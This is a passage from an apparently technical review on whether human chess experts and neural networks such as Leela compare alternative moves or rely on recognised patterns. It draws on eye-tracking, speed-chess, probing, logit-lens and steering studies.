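| Class C | – | 0% |

Every strong player quickly noticed the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find a shorter solution went on to the second version, where the smothered mate was unavailable, and all of them solved it. Bilalić and colleagues measure the size of the effect by comparing results with and without the familiar mate. International Masters did about as well with it as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well with it as Class B players did without it. Each of these gaps is three standard deviations of chess skill, or about 600 rating points. The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players is less informative because nobody in either group found the solution.

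The familiar idea also continued to slow players down on the second version. Players who had already tried the first version took 78 seconds on average to solve the second, while a group of similar strength who saw only the second version took 37 seconds.

For the eye-tracking experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave the two versions to new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found the shorter mate when both mates were possible, and everybody found it when the smothered mate was impossible. The researchers counted f7, g8 and g5 as squares that mattered only for the smothered mate, and b2, h6, h7 and g7 as squares that mattered only for the shorter one. They then measured the share of time each player spent looking at each set during the first ten seconds, the last five seconds and four equal periods in between.

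Players who had both mates available kept looking at the smothered-mate squares, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares of the shorter mate. Players in the other group at first divided their attention about equally between the two sets of squares, then concentrated on those of the shorter mate shortly before announcing it. The squares counted towards the shorter mate included h6, which the knight also passes through on its way to the smothered mate, but this overlap would, if anything, have hidden the effect.

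This is good evidence that players can overestimate how broadly they are searching. They might instead have been going over the familiar line repeatedly, or searching narrowly for a faster way to carry out the same attack. Bilalić and colleagues think a recognised pattern directs attention to the squares that fit it, so the player keeps finding reasons to believe in it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest motivation may also have contributed, because a player who has found a forced mate may feel the problem is already solved.

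The researchers also could not tell from gaze how far ahead the players were thinking. A player imagining the knight arriving on f7 four white moves from now looks at the same square as one checking whether f7 is currently defended.

### When the alternative is a different first move

The two mates in this experiment share their first move, so both would get the same letter under de Groot's rules, and a player who compared them would have considered only one candidate move. Sheridan and Reingold's experiment is more relevant to whether players compare first moves, because the familiar move was in one corner of the board and the best move was somewhere else.

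The participants were 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. Each had up to three minutes to choose a move in each of twelve positions, eight of which served only to disguise the study's purpose. In the other four, a familiar mating attack in the corner seemed to be available but did not quite work. The familiar move was a blunder in three of these positions and good, though not the best, in the fourth.

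Experts first looked at the corner after 0.4 seconds on average and club players after 0.7. When the familiar move was good, eight of the 17 players in each group chose it, and these players kept looking at the corner until they decided. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert played it and most club players avoided it. Both groups gradually looked away from the corner.

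Finding a flaw in the familiar attack seems to have freed players to look for something else. If so, the outcome of one branch changed how much attention the player gave to others, as the strict definition of search requires. But the result would also fit a player who follows one line, sees it fail and moves on to the next without ever comparing two moves. Another weakness is that every player saw the problems in the same order, with the good familiar move first and the three blunders later, so some may simply have become more suspicious of attacks in the corner.

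Sheridan and Reingold also counted *dwells*, unbroken visits to a region of the board. The experts who found a better move made more visits to the corner than the players who chose the familiar one, even though they spent a shrinking share of their time there. This resembles the non-immediate re-investigation in de Groot's protocols, but the interviews suggest that these experts were thinking about a new move when they looked back at the corner. They said they had ruled out the mate and then considered a knight move elsewhere on the board, and some had thought about how that knight could later join the attack in the corner.

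Gaze therefore gives a rough measure of breadth, meaning how many parts of the board a player examines. The measure is better if players also explain afterwards why they looked where they did. With only the percentage of looking time, researchers would have mistaken these experts' second plan for a failure to abandon the first.

### What players lose when they have less time

Recognising a pattern takes much less time than working through moves. Studies of fast chess are therefore based on the idea that if players still play nearly as well when they have to move fast, much of their skill must come from recognition.

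Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, faced four to eight strong opponents at once. He had much less time than usual for each move, yet his results corresponded to a rating only slightly below his usual one. "Slightly" is open to dispute, because a drop of 100 points would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth.

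Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected in 2003 that the study did not report how much Kasparov's results varied. They used a larger set of games, from six editions of a tournament in Monaco where top grandmasters played each other both at rapid speed and "blindfold", without seeing the pieces. They compared these with slower games between the same players. A move counted as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice.

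| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst concluded that the loss of time substantially harmed play, and that search therefore matters more than Gobet and Simon had allowed. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time. Gobet argued that cutting search so severely should have done more damage if search were the key to their skill. Gobet also supplied the missing information about Kasparov. With four more matches included, the median result was 2682, and the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points.

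Gobet's argument assumes that the quality of play should fall roughly in line with the number of positions examined, but a full tree of moves grows so quickly with depth that there is no reason to expect this. A player who considers b alternatives at every step and looks d moves ahead has b^d lines to examine. With a sixth of the time, the player loses only ln 6 / ln b moves of depth, which is about 1.3 moves if b is 4. Alternatively, the player could still look six moves ahead but consider three alternatives at each step instead of four, which reduces the number of lines from 4,096 to 729.

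Human players examine far fewer lines than this. At the other extreme, a player who follows a single line at a steady pace would lose five-sixths of its length. The same cut in time could therefore reduce a player's depth very little or a great deal, depending on how the search branches. A count of blunders can't show whether a hurried player gave up depth or breadth.

The blunder counts also have problems. As Gobet notes, a program with a threshold of 1.5 pawns catches only gross tactical errors, while top players more often lose through an accumulation of small ones. The counts also depend on the program. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) rechecked the same Monaco tournaments with a stronger one, and the rapid figure rose from 6.85 to 7.21 and the blindfold figure from 7.63 to 9.02. It did not recheck the classical games,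 so its results can't be used to recompute the disputed 36.5%. In the Monaco tournaments of 2002 to 2007, the rapid figure was down to 5.84. Jeremic and colleagues think this was mainly because ordinary tournaments had become faster after 2000 and players had adapted. If practice can reduce the effect of haste that much, the size of the effect at any one time is a poor guide to how much a skill depends on calculation.

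### Whether blitz leaves time to calculate

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. In three sets of tournaments, players' blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in their ratings, a correlation of 0.9. This does not by itself show that four-fifths of chess skill is recognition.

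But a correlation shows only that the same people do well in both kinds of chess. If every player calculates in blitz, but much less than usual, the best calculators will still tend to win. The conclusion holds only if blitz leaves almost no time for calculation, an assumption Chang and Lane challenged in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess, and Calculation Accuracy Increases With Expertise* (2016).

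Burns also predicted that a lack of time would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, but less so at higher levels, and found both effects. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested the related idea that strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. In games from both an internet chess server and world championship matches, differences in skill predicted the results less well as time limits tightened. They concluded that slow processes are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

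The two sides of this dispute disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gobet accepts that players both recognise and search, and built a computer model called SEARCH in which each step of look-ahead depends on recognition. The model recognises a pattern that suggests a move, simulates the board after that move, and looks for patterns there. In a version at roughly grandmaster level, 85% of the moves in the search come from learned patterns and the rest from general rules of thumb. Familiar patterns help the model look deeper because they suggest moves automatically, but they can also shorten its search because it can evaluate positions sooner.

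If human players find each move by recognition, a strong player in a hurry may still look ahead along one line. Good play at high speed would then be evidence against a wide, slow search, but it would not rule out a quick look at two or three short lines.

### Fitting a search model to a player's moves

SEARCH predicts how an average player of a given skill should behave. Another approach is to adjust a model's settings to best reproduce a particular person's moves, as van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues did in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). They used a simpler game than chess, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins.

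Their model has three parts. The first scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to make four. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and subtracts the opponent's total. It also raises the score for pieces near the centre.

The second part builds a tree of future positions, one round at a time:

1. It lists the possible moves from the current position and judges the position after each one.
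2. It discards any move that looks worse than the best one by more than a set threshold.
3. It follows the line that now looks best for both players to its end and repeats the first two steps there.
4. It passes the new judgements back up the tree, assuming that each player picks what is best for them. This can make a different first move look best, in which case the next round continues from that one.
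5. After each round it stops with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, it runs for ten rounds on average.

The third part adds human error. The model sometimes misses a pattern, its judgements are slightly random, and it occasionally plays a random move.

The researchers can't write down the probability that such a model will choose a given move, so they estimate it by simulation. They run the model on a position that the person faced until it makes the same move as the person. If this takes K attempts, the estimate of the logarithm of the probability is

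−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or 0 if the first attempt matches. A match on the third attempt gives −1.5. Single estimates are very noisy, but they are right on average, so the researchers can add them up over many moves and look for the settings with the highest total.

The researchers calculate planning depth by running the fitted model and averaging the length of the principal variation in its trees, rather than fitting it as one of the settings. By this measure, stronger players planned further ahead than weaker ones, in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. Experts also missed fewer patterns. In a separate memory test, they reconstructed the patterns on a board more accurately, which supports that part of the model.

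### How much a good fit proves

A model can predict people's moves well without resembling their thinking. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that assigns a probability to every legal chess move but has no information about the pieces or the board. Its only inputs are a few numbers describing the player's skill and the values that a strong chess program gives to the moves. The program does all the searching, and the model includes no assumption about whether the player searched.

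Van Opheusden and colleagues tested whether their model of human play could predict how long people took and where they looked, as well as which moves they chose. They also compared it with versions that lacked some of its parts, including the search tree, and asked observers to tell its games from games between people. Response times are evidence about the total amount of search, because a larger tree should take longer to build. They are weak evidence about the tree's shape, since ten rounds of search on one line could take as long as two rounds on each of five. Eye movements are more useful for judging breadth, because they can show that a player looked at squares for moves they did not choose.

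Planning depth measures the length of only one line. A player who works out a single line six moves deep and dismisses everything else at a glance has a planning depth of six, and so does a player who works out four lines to that depth and picks the best. The fitted threshold for discarding moves gives some indication of breadth, but it is hard to estimate from moves alone. A player who never noticed a good alternative will make the same choice as one who examined it and wrongly rejected it, and in the model, a missed pattern, a strict threshold or an early stop could each produce that choice.

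The fit is also hard to use as evidence that people compare lines, because the model compares moves in every round, whatever its settings, so any player fitted with it will appear to do so too. The natural test would be a rival model that has the same patterns and kinds of error but follows only its first idea, switching to a safe move if that idea fails. The test would have to use positions where the two models predict different moves, such as those with two promising first moves that both lead to an advantage, where the move that looks less attractive at first leads to the larger one. The comparing model would find the better move more often than the single-line model, which would usually stop at the first good result.

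## Behavioural tests of networks: puzzle depth, confidence and extra computation

Researchers can also test a network's behaviour by giving it harder positions or more time and counting its mistakes. The reasoning is that looking ahead takes computation, so a network that looks ahead should make more mistakes when there is more to work out.

### What looking ahead costs

Following one line for d moves means working out d positions. A full tree with b choices at every step contains

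b + b² + … + b^d

positions. With three choices and a depth of three, that is 39 positions against 3 for the single line, and at a depth of six it is 1,092 against 6. But the modest search at issue here follows only a few lines, and k lines of depth d contain k × d positions, or 9 for three lines of three moves. Parallel scoring works out the same nine, so cost can't tell it apart from search.

Puzzle depth doesn't separate the explanations well either. If a network gets each step of a d-move line right independently with probability q, it gets the whole line right with probability q^d. With q at 0.95, it succeeds on 86% of three-move lines and 63% of nine-move lines. This decline should appear whether the network follows one line or several. A network that recognises a multi-move pattern has no separate steps to get wrong, but its accuracy could still fall with depth if long combinations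 were rarer in training.

The number of plausible moves is more informative. Suppose k first moves look equally good and only one wins. A network that works out one of them, and guesses among the rest if it fails, is right with probability

1/k + (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 2/k,

which is 100% for two moves, 67% for three and 20% for ten. A network that works out all k lines should do about as well with ten as with two, until it runs out of room to store them.

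Parallel computation weakens these predictions. An ordinary program takes longer to examine more positions, but a network like Leela does the same amount of arithmetic on every board, so any difficulty in examining more positions can show up only in its mistakes. It can also advance many branches at the same time. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) calculate that, in a path-finding task with k branches of length m, following the branches one after another takes up to k × m steps, while following them all at once takes only m. If each step needed one layer, three six-move lines would need up to 18 layers in sequence but only 6 in parallel, and Leela has 15.

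Accuracy can also fall with depth where there is nothing to search. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave language models Sokoban levels consisting of a straight corridor with one box and one target. The models reasoned in writing before answering, yet their results worsened steadily once the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to miscounted squares, with small errors compounding as in the formula above.

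### Composed chess problems and Leela's confidence

In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela on depth and on confidence, by comparing its policy and value outputs. If the policy output picks the first move of a mating combination because the network has found the mate, the value output should show that White is winning. If the network has only recognised a promising kind of move, the value output might stay low.

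The test used problems invented by chess composers, which look unlike ordinary games and usually have a first move that is hard to guess. A network that relied on familiar patterns should find them difficult. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, then removed those with made-up rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White was winning easily and the challenge was to find the fastest mate, which Leela's training doesn't reward. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten White moves.

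Leela's policy output chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. It solved the deeper mates more often than the shallower ones, the reverse of what p.b. expected from a network that calculates. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% on those it missed. When White was far enough behind in material, the average fell to zero even on solved problems, whereas a person who had found the mate would ignore the material deficit.

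p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles or at predicting results. The results did leave room for a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. To settle the matter, p.b. thought, one would need control over the training data or much better tools for examining networks.

Puzzle depth provides the weaker half of the evidence. As p.b. pointed out, the composer of a short problem has fewer moves to create something beautiful, so the first move is probably more surprising. Longer problems would then have easier first moves, which could have hidden the extra difficulty of a longer line.

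The confidence result is harder to dismiss. Suppose Leela gives a 100% chance of winning whenever it has calculated the winning line, and 30% whenever it has picked the right move without doing so. An average of 40% would then mean that it had calculated the win in only one solved problem out of seven. The true fraction may be even lower, because p.b. found no group of solved problems with noticeably high confidence, and differences in material could explain part of the gap between 30% and 40%.

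Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard to show what Leela normally does. In many of them, the network might have found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. Jenner's study had discarded puzzles whose first move a much weaker network also found, so that a correct answer was better evidence that Leela had found the tactic. p.b. had considered this filter but expected people to object that it would select exactly the puzzles such networks are bad at.

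Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not accept that these puzzles ruled out a larger contribution. The reply is convincing on this point, because a low value on a problem that Leela solved by luck is not evidence about problems that it solves by looking ahead. Missed problems are ambiguous too, because Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela sometimes computes a winning move in its middle layers and then rejects it.

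p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on unusual tasks such as *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A general look-ahead algorithm should adapt to these quickly, whereas many learned patterns would become useless. Both p.b. and Jenner doubted that the result would be easy to interpret. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, mostly because of something close to pattern recognition. Failure would be ambiguous as well, since a network might look ahead using a fixed assumption that the opponent resists.

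In the closest experiment to this test, researchers changed the starting position or the pieces instead of the goal. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network that was trained to copy moves from games and still played legal moves in very unfamiliar positions. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. Either flexible patterns or limited look-ahead could produce this behaviour.

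### Ordinary puzzles show a different trend

Leela does better on deeper mates, but this does not hold for every network and every set of puzzles. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), networks that answer chess puzzles by generating an image or a video found the first move of a forced mate less often as the mate became longer. They still found it in 64.4% of mates that took four or more of the player's own moves, which was better than their accuracy on puzzles without a mate.

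The same study used Connect Four, where a program can calculate exactly how far away a forced win is. The image network kept the win in 81.5% of hard positions when the win was one to three of its own moves away, and in 72.5% when it was twelve or more away. This small decline is poor evidence that the network worked through twelve moves, because a simple rule that looked one move ahead kept the win in more than half of the positions at every distance.

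How a network's accuracy changes with puzzle depth also depends partly on what its training rewarded. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a Leela network that had learned from a search program was trained further by playing against itself without search. It became better at short mates and worse at long ones. For mates in five, the probability of producing the whole solution fell to 7% of its earlier level.

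A network can also solve puzzles accurately without comparing moves itself. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network that takes a position and one legal move as input and estimates the chance of winning after that move. An outside program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest version got every move of the solution right in 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people.

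The network evaluates each first move in a separate run, so its evaluation of one move cannot affect its evaluation of another. This is parallel scoring by design, or something simpler if the network doesn't look ahead within a run. It still scored higher than Leela's policy output, which Ruoss and colleagues measured at 88.6%, so even a near-perfect puzzle score would not show that Leela searches.

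### Giving a network time before it acts

Another test adds computation on the same puzzle, which requires a *recurrent* network, one that applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations from one step to the next. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained such networks on Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. After training, they kept the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, though a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

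Guez and colleagues counted this as evidence of planning because they defined planning by behaviour, including the ability to benefit from extra time. Their definition does not specify what the network computes during that time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the training and examined the effect of extra steps in more detail. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and more than sixteen made it slightly worse. With the six extra steps, the network newly solved 6.9% of all levels but failed another 2.2% that it had previously solved.

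The network also sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Most of these loops began within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to stand still for six steps removed about three-quarters of these early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the network stand still just as a loop was about to begin, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route as it did after looping for at least 30 steps. The network therefore seems to have needed the extra time to compute rather than the movement. Its internal plan, which they read with probes, also improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

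These gains could come from examining more alternatives, looking further ahead or correcting a bad initial plan. Some evidence supports looking further ahead, because the levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, and the plan grew longer during the extra steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a similar network refined its plan in all its layers while it waited.

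There is also good evidence for error correction. On the levels that the network solved only with extra time, the network without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one case, it blocked one box's path while moving another. With six extra steps of computation, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both. We would expect this if the network extended its plan far enough to discover the blockage, which does not require comparing the plan with a complete alternative.

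Taufeeque and colleagues tested breadth indirectly by counting how many positions A*, a standard search program, had to expand to solve each level. This count was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed. If the network tried alternatives one after another, as A* does, the relationship would probably have been stronger. But a network that examined alternatives in parallel would not need more steps for a level with more of them, and one with better rules of thumb might never consider most of the positions A* expands. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

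More time did not remove every limit on depth. In long zig-zag levels with a straightforward route, a version of the network adapted to larger boards solved every size up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much extra time it was given.

Results on chess puzzles were similar but weaker. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) found that recurrent networks solved somewhat more hard puzzles when they ran for more rounds. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), the accuracy of some of these networks fell sharply after about 70 rounds. Feeding the original position back into the network in every round and changing the training largely prevented this "overthinking", as the paper called it. Some of the benefit or harm from extra rounds may therefore depend on how stable the network's activations are, which has little to do with how many moves it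 considers.

### Changing the number of alternatives

To separate breadth from depth, an experimenter has to control both. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) controls size by using graphs of 16 linked points, in which the distance a search must cover grows from 2 links to 12. But when the number of reachable points is held constant, breadth falls as depth rises.

Xu and colleagues varied the two independently. Their puzzles have a starting point with several branches of equal length, and the target lies at the end of one of them. The model must name the first point on that branch. Since the labels are random and the branches look alike, nothing near the start shows which branch is correct.

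Results are reported as a *skill* score, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, so that puzzles with different numbers of branches are comparable. On a puzzle with k branches, a network that follows one branch from the start and, if it is wrong, guesses among the rest should score 1/(k − 1). The table compares this prediction with the results of GPT-5.4, which was given no examples and had to answer without written reasoning.

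| | 2 branches | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted: one branch, then a guess | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4, branch length 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4, branch length 4 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4, branch length 5 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4, branch length 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Adding branches barely changed the results, but adding length made them much worse. This rules out following one branch forwards and then guessing, but it doesn't show that the model followed every branch. A model can instead work out a single line in reverse by tracing the only path back from the target, which takes the same number of steps however many branches there are.

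Other results from Xu and colleagues favour this explanation for at least some models. A small transformer they trained from scratch concentrated its attention on the correct path when it solved puzzles with three or more branches. They also tested a fine-tuned language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on longer branches than it had trained on. In 95% of its errors, it named a point too far along the correct branch, as if it had started from the target and stopped too early. The small transformer also failed with ten branches of length three, which the larger models handled easily, so breadth can exceed a network's capacity even when the method needs no search.

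Working backward from the goal is harder in chess, because a player usually has many endings to aim for and an opponent who can prevent them. Board games are therefore better for studying the effects of breadth. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. The models reasoned in writing, so Chen and colleagues could turn 9,696 of their transcripts into search trees, much as de Groot did with his players.

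The 14 models whose full reasoning was available looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, compared with an estimated four to six for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and once Chen and colleagues took this into account, depth made no detectable difference to how often a model won. They then compared two rules for predicting each choice from its tree. A rule that judged only the position immediately after each first move predicted the choices better than one that used the whole tree. The first rule was right and the second wrong on 1,236 turns, while the reverse was true on 512. Deleting parts of the written reasoning also suggested that the choice depended mainly on the shallow positions.

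A model can write out a long line and then make little use of it when choosing a move. The evidence for breadth is less direct, because the researchers did not set how many moves each model considered, and a stronger model may simply find more good ones. One model played better when Chen and colleagues set it to reason for longer, but that setting enlarged the whole tree, not just the number of first moves.

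## Reading future moves and unused alternatives out of a network's activations

Behavioural tests can show that a network handles many branches, but not how. Decoding studies look for the branches in the network's activations. If Leela's activations contained the continuations of both the knight sacrifice and the bishop capture, that would be evidence against single-line look-ahead, but not yet evidence of search.

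### What a probe has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little on its own. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe can perfectly predict something that never varies without getting any information from the activations. Future chess moves vary, but not evenly. In tactical puzzles, many land near the enemy king, so a probe can beat random guessing just by learning where moves usually land. The activations also contain the board position, from which the probe might compute part of the answer.

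The usual control is a copy of the network with random weights. It captures both effects because its activations still contain the position in scrambled form and it has learned no chess. Only accuracy above what the probe achieves on this copy is evidence about the trained network.

Even this control is imperfect. A trained network may compute which squares each piece attacks, and a probe could find a future move more easily from that map than from a scrambled board, even if the network never singled out the move. This is a good reason to use simple probes, which can compute less on their own.

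### From the third move to the seventh

Jenner and colleagues used a *bilinear* probe, which can do little more than compare two squares at a time. In the running example, White's first move lands on g6, and the probe has to find h4, where the third move lands. It gives every square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6).

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y, and U and V are tables of learned numbers that shrink each list to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two short lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe then turns the scores into probabilities, as the policy output does. A second probe of the same form starts from h4 and finds the square the piece comes from.

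Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the landing square of the third move 92% of the time. Its accuracy was 15% on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, while guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time. The probe and the puzzles therefore account for some of the accuracy, but far from all of it.

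Cruz also trained probes for later moves, up to the seventh. The puzzles were seven moves long, with the first two moves landing on the same square and each later move on a new one. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still higher than on a random network. Cruz had only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles of all types, so having too few training examples may explain part of the decline. Accuracy rose through most of the network and dropped sharply at the last layer, probably because the network has to output only the next move.

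Neither study tests for alternatives, because both trained their probes only on the moves of the correct line. The probes would score the same whether or not Leela also represented the continuation of the bishop capture. They show that the future of the chosen move can be read from the activations. Detecting an alternative would require a probe that reads the future of a move the network did not choose.

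### How Leela's favourite move changes from layer to layer

Sandmann and colleagues, in a study revised in November 2026, used the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output stage to an intermediate layer. They ran a board through Leela up to a given layer, switched off everything that the later layers would have added, and passed the result to the policy output. They kept the rescaling that Leela applies to its activations after each step. This gives a probability for every legal move after every layer. Because the method requires no trained probe, it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself, though it can misread activations that are not yet in the form the output stage normally receives.

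To check that the readings meant something, Sandmann and colleagues had them play chess against each other. Readings from the middle layers played badly, but far better than early ones. The Elo rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after layer 5 (the 15 layers are numbered from 0 to 14), 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2268.

They then took 10,000 positions from computer games and compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is

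τ = (pairs of moves in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was typically negative in the early layers, stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. Meanwhile the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p ln p, changed little. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many moves and low when a few moves have most of it. If Leela started out undecided and gradually settled on a move, the entropy would fall. Instead, the middle layers favour some moves about as strongly as the final layer does, but they are different moves.

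One puzzle in the study is almost a mirror image of the running example. Black sacrifices a knight on g3 with check, White's h-pawn takes it, and Black's rook mates on h6. The table shows how the top-ranked first move changes.

| Reading | Favourite first move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | Queen to f2 | 24% | 7% |
| Layer 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26% | 8% |
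| Layer 5 | Rook takes on e5 | 24% | 15% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 11 | Knight to g3 | 39% | 39% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% | 49% |
| Final output | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

From layer 6 on, this looks like one of de Groot's protocols, with the knight move taken up, dropped for a queen check, taken up again, dropped for a rook move and finally played. Under de Groot's rules, that would count as three candidate moves and two non-immediate returns.

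But the lens always ranks some move first, whether or not the network has analysed any. It ranks queen to f2 first even before the first layer, when no information has passed between squares. A top-ranked move in this table counts as a branch only if the network has also computed something about what follows it. There is no sign of that for the queen check on g1, which loses the queen. Sandmann and colleagues attribute its top ranking to a learned rule of thumb that queen checks are often important.

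Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela favors the rook move at layer 12 because it may pin White's h-pawn and threaten the king. But the same move also gives mate at the end of the winning line. Leela seems to store information about a future move at the square where that move will land, so the lens may be showing Black's second move as if it were the first. In that case, the rook move is part of the same line as the knight sacrifice, not an alternative to it.

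The top-ranked move can also change from layer to layer without any comparison between moves. This can happen when different layers add to the scores of different moves, even if no move's score depends on another's. The sequence of top-ranked moves may therefore include moves whose continuations the network never computed, and omit lines that it computed but never ranked first. To turn the sequence into a list of candidates, researchers would also have to find each leading move's continuation in the activations.

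### Puzzles that Leela solves and then loses

Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzles* for puzzles where Leela ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find all of the player's later moves when shown the positions where those moves arise.

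The lens always ranks some move first, so some of these early solutions must be luck. For example, an early layer that ranks captures highly will sometimes put the right capture first. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first just before the network's last processing step, so most of them were not early accidents. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

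Sandmann and colleagues also trained bilinear probes on these puzzles. The probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the random-network control was also less accurate than on solved puzzles. Since Leela had not chosen the right first move, the researchers had to give the probe the square where that move would land. Interventions on the same puzzles also indicated look-ahead.

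So Leela's activations contain the continuation of a move that it does not play, which is closer to an unused alternative than anything in the earlier probe results. But these probes still tested only for the correct line. The result doesn't show that Leela also worked out the future of the quiet move, because a network that follows one line and tends to play safe would produce the same result.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether such a habit was responsible. They measured each layer's preferences using terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each term c, they calculated

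preference = Σ p(m) × [c after move m − c before it],

summing over all legal moves. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then tried to reverse the second of these preferences by *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. They used 10,000 ordinary positions to calculate the direction in which a small change would most increase Leela's preference for reducing threats, and pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. The push was half the typical size of the activations and the same for every square of every board. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Pushes in 50 random directions helped much less.

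With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than restore lost solutions. Part of its effect must come from making the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

The steering result also makes it less likely that Leela rejected each sacrifice because it had calculated a better result for the quiet move. If it had, a single push calculated from unrelated positions would probably not reverse the decision so often. A general bias against risky moves is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't rule out search, since a network could compare two outcomes and then apply the bias to the result.

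### Whether the policy output compares outcomes

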